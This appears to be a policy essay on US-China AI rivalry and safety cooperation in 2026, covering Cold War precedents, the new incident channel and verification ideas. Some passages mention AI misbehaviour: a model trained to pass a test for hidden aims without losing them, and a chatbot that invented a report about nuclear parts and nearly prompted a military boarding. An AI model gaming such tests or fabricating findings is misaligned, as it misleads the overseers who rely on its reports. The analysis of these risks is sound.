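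ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the assumption that the next two years will decide the competition, and notes that Amodei published a similar account of two scenarios in January 2025. If the decisive period comes later, the United States would have to hold its lead for much longer, and China would have more time to make its own chips.

Rendall and colleagues also warn that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If each of five capable developers had an independent 10% chance of releasing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one did so would be 41%. A careful leader reduces this danger only if it can use its lead to find safety methods that the others will adopt, or to build defences against their mistakes.

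Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has more room to slow down than its lead of a few months suggests, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI does more of the research, that computing power would let American developers speed up again if they had to. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. If five companies split the American computing power equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project.

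## Cooperation on AI safety between rivals

A country that is well ahead can slow down without asking anyone, but it can't find out by itself whether its rival is being careful. For that the two governments have to cooperate, which they can do to different degrees:

- In talks, officials meet and exchange views. This costs them little except time.
- When governments share information, one tells the other something it would not otherwise have known, for example that one of its AI models has broken into a foreign network.
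- With common standards, both apply the same test or rule at home, and each trusts the other to do so.
- With verified limits, both accept a ceiling on something, such as the computing power of a training run, and each can check that the other stays below it.

By early December 2026, the United States and China were talking about AI safety and had agreed to tell each other about serious incidents. They had no common tests or verified limits.

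### Does rivalry prevent cooperation or require it?

Sceptics argue that rivals won't cooperate on anything important. A government that cares about its lead judges an agreement by who gains more from it, so it may refuse one that would make both countries safer if its rival would gain more. It also suspects that its rival wants to cheat or learn secrets. If it believes the winner of a race takes everything, it will see even a rival's caution as a chance to pull ahead, as in the two-state game.

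The opposite view is that rivals need cooperation more than friends do. The United States hardly needs an emergency line to tell Britain that a model has malfunctioned, because neither country would mistake the other's accident for an attack. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, applies this view to the United States and China, arguing that where major powers distrust each other deeply, one could easily mistake a cyber incident involving AI for deliberate escalation. The centre adds that neither country would benefit if small groups could use AI to misuse biology.

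These views conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different levels of cooperation. Distrust between rivals makes a phone line more valuable but inspections harder to arrange. The sceptics' view still implies that governments that believe they are in a race will hold talks but go no further, and this prediction can be tested against the record.

### What the Cold War precedents are worth

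During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963, their governments agreed to set up the first hotline, a direct teletype link. The agreement didn't limit weapons or require the two sides to trust each other. The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is a 1971 agreement in which each side promised to notify the other immediately of any accident or unauthorised act that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk war. In 1987, the two countries agreed to open "risk reduction centres" staffed around the clock.

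Agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit weapons depended on what each side could check. The 1963 test ban covered the air, space and the sea, where each country could detect the other's explosions from a distance. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviets offered three, so the treaty left those tests out, and both countries carried out hundreds more. In 1972 they froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. They didn't limit warheads, because satellites couldn't count them, and both countries then put several on each missile.

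The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly ran a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet and American inspectors first visited each other's missile sites under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, when the Cold War was already easing.

AI is harder to limit than missiles because counting chips doesn't reveal what they are used for. A limit on large training runs would also make efficient training methods more valuable, much as limits on launchers made it worthwhile to put more warheads on each missile. An agreement might slow AI but shift research in directions the negotiators didn't expect.

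The nuclear powers also shared knowledge about safety. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government announced nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. By September, governments had adopted a convention requiring early warning of such accidents, and in 1989 reactor operators from both blocs founded an association to exchange safety lessons. An AI accident produces no fallout, so outsiders may never hear of one that stays inside a laboratory. If an accident harms a foreign network, the victims may notice but not know who was responsible.

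The United States helped the Soviet Union make its nuclear weapons safer by describing permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without a code. When China asked for similar help in the 1990s, Washington refused because it feared revealing too much about American weapon design. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compared such cases and traced the difference partly to the technology. Engineers could explain early locks in outline, but later ones were part of the weapon's inner workings. The same problem arises with AI because some safety methods are hard to explain without also explaining how to build a better model.

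### From Bletchley to Delhi

In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration was not binding, and China did not join the governments that agreed with leading companies the next day on testing models before release.

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs, found "very limited consensus" and no material outcome in Beijing's account. The Americans had complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American restrictions. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.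 The agreement did not require either country to change anything it was known to be doing, but it was the first time the two leaders had agreed on a limit on the use of AI.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain, by contrast, objected that the statement was too vague about global governance and didn't deal properly with national security. A year later in Delhi, all three endorsed a declaration of voluntary principles, although Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, repeated that his government rejected global governance of AI.

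The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI in August 2025. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) reports that its vice-minister attended the launch of the dialogue that September and called for all countries to have an equal right to develop AI and an equal part in decisions about it. In February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against the panel's membership, and the United States called the panel an overreach.

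China signed more of these texts than the United States, but this is weak evidence that it is more willing to accept limits, because none of the texts would have restricted a Chinese laboratory. The American refusals are easier to interpret, because Washington was rejecting international bodies and rules and kept doing so in 2026 while it opened talks with Beijing.

### The incident channel

After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, his treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", as quoted in Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed a few days later that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI. But its spokesman described a much broader purpose, improving AI governance for the benefit of the whole world, according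 to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. He told reporters that the world's two leading AI powers had to move "from opaque to more transparency" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that negotiators kept chip export controls out of the talks.

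Six days later, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The new channel was closer to what Washington had wanted than to what Beijing usually asks for. On 28 September a foreign journalist asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether its position had changed, since China had long favoured a broad multilateral approach and the channel covered only incidents between two countries. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not answer directly. He said the United Nations should be the main forum and China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, according to the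 Chinese service of Sputnik, a Russian state news agency (2026). China can take part in the American scheme without giving up its own, especially as it had founded the World AI Cooperation Organization two months earlier.

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also expected them to set up a direct line to warn each other of serious incidents, but said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If the two countries exchanged testing methods, that would be a first step towards common standards.

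### Shenzhen, Miami and Manchester

The Commerce Department issued its tighter chip rules on 16 November, three days before the next Trump–Xi meeting. The meeting went ahead in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he accepted that the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. Xi called on the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep the technology under human control. The Chinese account of their meeting describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

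BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) goes further than the other accounts by reporting an agreement. Without a text or confirmation from either government, the phrase "minimum guardrails" is weak evidence of a deal.

The most important result may concern weapons. Bessent told CNBC on 20 November that the two presidents had agreed humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This would go well beyond the Lima agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) relies on Bessent alone, and his two phrases mean different things. A ship's defence system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would break a rule about "any" decision but probably not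 one about "major" actions. In the same interview, Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit of large economies. The summit is scheduled for 14 and 15 December (Global Governance Media, *G20 USA The Miami Summit*, 2026). A wider agreement on AI there looks unlikely. A White House official said in September that the US would press members not to create new bodies to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026).

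Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and has a more ambitious plan. On 30 November its prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Human oversight is the easiest of these to agree on, since both superpowers already endorse some version of it. Independent checks would be the hardest, because they could require the kind of outside scrutiny that Washington has been rejecting, and China has never let foreign inspectors into its AI laboratories.

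### What would count as an incident?

Neither the United States nor China has published who would staff their emergency AI notification channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what either should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The gaps probably reflect unfinished negotiations. A week after the governments announced the channel, Brown's *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (2026) still described it as a system the United States would propose. According to a Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), the main dispute is over who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security.

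How much an alert about an AI accident reassures a rival depends on how often the sender reports real accidents and how often it passes off attacks as accidents. Suppose an AI agent from China shuts down the computers of an American port, and officials in Washington think there is a 20% chance that Beijing ordered it. Suppose also that Beijing would send an alert after 90% of real accidents, and a false alert after half of its attacks, as cover. An alert then lowers the estimated chance of an attack to 12%. If no alert comes, the estimate rises to 56%, because Beijing would usually have reported an accident. If Beijing reported only half of its real accidents, neither an alert nor silence would change the estimate.

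A channel for reporting AI incidents can be useless if one side uses it unreliably, and if it usually works well, silence after an incident is more alarming. Both governments therefore have a reason to start with a short list of incidents they are sure they can report. They would also need their developers to tell them about incidents within hours, because the AI agents involved may belong to a private company, as they did in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

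In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing forum that draws on the two countries' experience with their 1998 military maritime agreement. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see some value in them. But Beijing has tended to cut off contact to show displeasure, so it may do so when an AI channel would be most useful. China cancelled the maritime meetings in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan. In February 2023 its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to develop a habit of talking first.

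### The same words with different meanings

The U.S. and Chinese governments' September statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". An American who proposes cooperation on AI safety probably means preventing accidents and loss of control. A Chinese official who agrees to cooperate on *anquan* may also mean protecting networks from foreign hackers, or keeping forbidden political content out of chatbots. The two could agree to alert each other to AI safety problems and then send alerts about different things.

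"Strategic stability" is another example. Cold War strategists used it for a balance of forces in which neither side would gain by striking first. Chinese officials now use it for the whole relationship, including trade and Taiwan. The White House adopted the phrase in May and spoke of "fairness and reciprocity". ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that China's ambassador in Washington added "respect" to that pair at a dinner in November. At the same dinner, Bessent spoke only of "balance and reciprocity". For Beijing, respect includes an end to American attempts to hold back Chinese technology, so it can see a tighter chip rule as a breach of the relationship in which the AI talks take place.

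Unofficial talks are a better place to define terms. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes a meeting at which Chinese and American experts worked through specific scenarios to understand what each side meant by "loss of control". They also practised responding to AI systems that behave inconsistently. Such experts cannot bind their governments, but they can agree on definitions that officials may later use.

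### Why did talks begin during a race?

American officials spoke of beating China throughout 2025 and 2026, and in 2026 they also proposed a safety channel with China. The race narrative therefore doesn't prevent all cooperation. Because the narrative hardly changed between the two years, it also can't explain why the talks began when they did.

Fear of incidents is one explanation. In May, a month after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, Bessent expressed concern about models in the hands of non-state actors. Huxiu also relays a CNN report of a near miss in spring 2026, when an American intelligence analyst used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrote that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air to support a boarding when a senior analyst reread the report and found it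 baseless. CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before Bessent proposed the channel, but neither government has connected the two. Asia Times (2026) notes that Reuters had reported plans for an AI dialogue in July, so the publicity cannot have started the talks. The incident itself may still have worried officials who knew of it.

A second explanation is that AI was one item in a larger bargain. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that Bessent and He negotiated over tariffs and AI in the same meetings. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) argues that, at the May summit, Beijing wanted to prolong the trade truce and put off new tariffs and export controls. Agreeing to talk about AI was an easy way to keep the mood friendly, but if that was the only aim, there were easier subjects. In Ng's *Trump,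 Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), George Chen of the Asia Group consultancy says that farm trade was much simpler to advance than AI.

American politics probably helped too. The September announcement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation and came shortly before the midterm elections. Talks with China let Trump show concern about AI without restricting American companies.

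Fear of incidents best explains why the two sides agreed on a warning line, since such a line is of little use to a trade negotiator, but the trade talks best explain who negotiated it and when. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. If it collapses and the warning line survives, the case that fear of incidents motivated the agreement will be much stronger.

People in both countries fitted the talks into a story of competition. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials said the talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times said Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) had already concluded in the spring that strategic competition was unchanged and that future meetings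 would only manage tensions. This framing makes the talks easier to defend at home but limits what they can achieve, because an official who has justified a dialogue as a way to learn about the rival will find it hard to justify revealing anything in return. So far, the sceptics' prediction that rivals will stop at talking has held up fairly well, though the incident channel may be an exception once it works.

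### Safety research that rivals can share

Rivals could go further than exchanging alerts and exchange research too, if it doesn't help the other side compete. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall et al., 2025) suggests judging each area of research by four dangers. Cooperation could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a flaw in shared software. The paper applies these tests to four areas. The examples in the table are illustrations.

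| Area | Example | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking what a data centre has trained | An inspection device could also spy |
| Protocols | Agreeing when to report an incident | Little, if the text stays general |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model can help make a pathogen | The questions may teach the rival something dangerous |
| Infrastructure | Giving AI agents verifiable identities | One side could build in hidden access |

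Bucknall and colleagues find that verification and protocols are the most suitable areas of AI safety for rivals to cooperate on. A protocol describes what people should do and need not reveal how any model works. A method for checking compliance with a treaty is useful to a state only if its rival trusts the method too, so verification research cannot benefit only one side.

Yonadav Shavit proposed one way to verify how AI chips are used in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are working on. The developer keeps a record of its training, and inspectors check that the fingerprints from a random sample of chips match the record. If 1% of the chips in a data centre had been used for a forbidden project, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. Inspectors can only sample chips they know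 about, so the method also requires a reliable count of chips, including smuggled ones.

Methods for making models behave as intended are harder to share. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way to train models on human preferences, partly as safety research, and the method later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Even sharing a test for hidden aims could be risky, because a careless developer might train its model to pass the test without removing the aims.

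Laboratories in the United States and China already publish a great deal of AI safety research, which anyone can read without a treaty. Governments matter most when the work needs information companies won't publish, such as incident records, or when both countries have to accept the result, as with verification. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers a discussion at Brookings of practical steps toward cooperation. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings has suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

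### Could another story replace the race?

Some critics of the race narrative want politicians to tell a story of shared danger instead, in which humanity faces a technology that nobody fully controls and things end well only if the powers restrain themselves together. The best precedent is Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 joint statement in Geneva that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years later they signed the treaty on medium-range missiles. Gorbachev had many other reasons to want a treaty, but the statement helped by giving both leaders a way to describe concessions as something other than defeat.

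Scientists have shown that people from rival countries can tell a shared story about the risks of AI. In Beijing in March 2024, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao agreed on several "red lines", including that AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval. Agreeing was easier for them than it would be for a president, because they did not have to slow down any laboratories or answer to voters.

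Relying on a narrative to restrain rivals may be naive, because it restrains only those who believe it. A government could repeat the narrative in public while racing in secret, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. This risk is a good reason to insist on verification, but not to reject talks about incidents, since a government would lose little by holding them if the other side turned out to be insincere.

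Another objection is that talk of shared danger helps the rival. Trump has argued that slowing down would help China catch up, and an American who believed in shared danger might also want to relax the chip controls as a gesture. Some Chinese commentators suspect that American safety warnings are an excuse to keep China behind. Both objections can be right about different measures. A pause that freezes the present ranking favours the United States, while one that only American laboratories observe favours China. But the same measure cannot give each country an advantage over the other, so if hawks in both countries say an agreement favours the rival, at least one group is wrong.

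Fear of AI can start a race as easily as it can stop one. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would be extremely dangerous, which is why he wants democracies to build it first. Whether a danger brings rivals together depends on who would be harmed and by whom. People who fear that China will use AI as a weapon have a reason to get ahead of China, but those who fear that a model will escape its developers' control, or that terrorists will use it to make a pathogen, have a reason to want Chinese laboratories to be careful and to help them if necessary. If a politician warns only that AI is dangerous, listeners can draw either conclusion.

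A less dramatic narrative is that AI is a large industry in which many countries can prosper. It removes the prize that makes racing attractive, and much of the Chinese government's language about AI already fits it. But it gives no one a reason to staff an emergency line around the clock.

In his November speech, Bessent described two competitors who face a shared danger and each need to know when the other has had an accident. This narrative was the first to lead to an agreement, probably because a government can adopt it and still hope to win. It gives governments enough reason to set up an incident channel and perhaps common tests. Verified limits on the most powerful systems would require more of both governments, because each would have to accept that it might never win.
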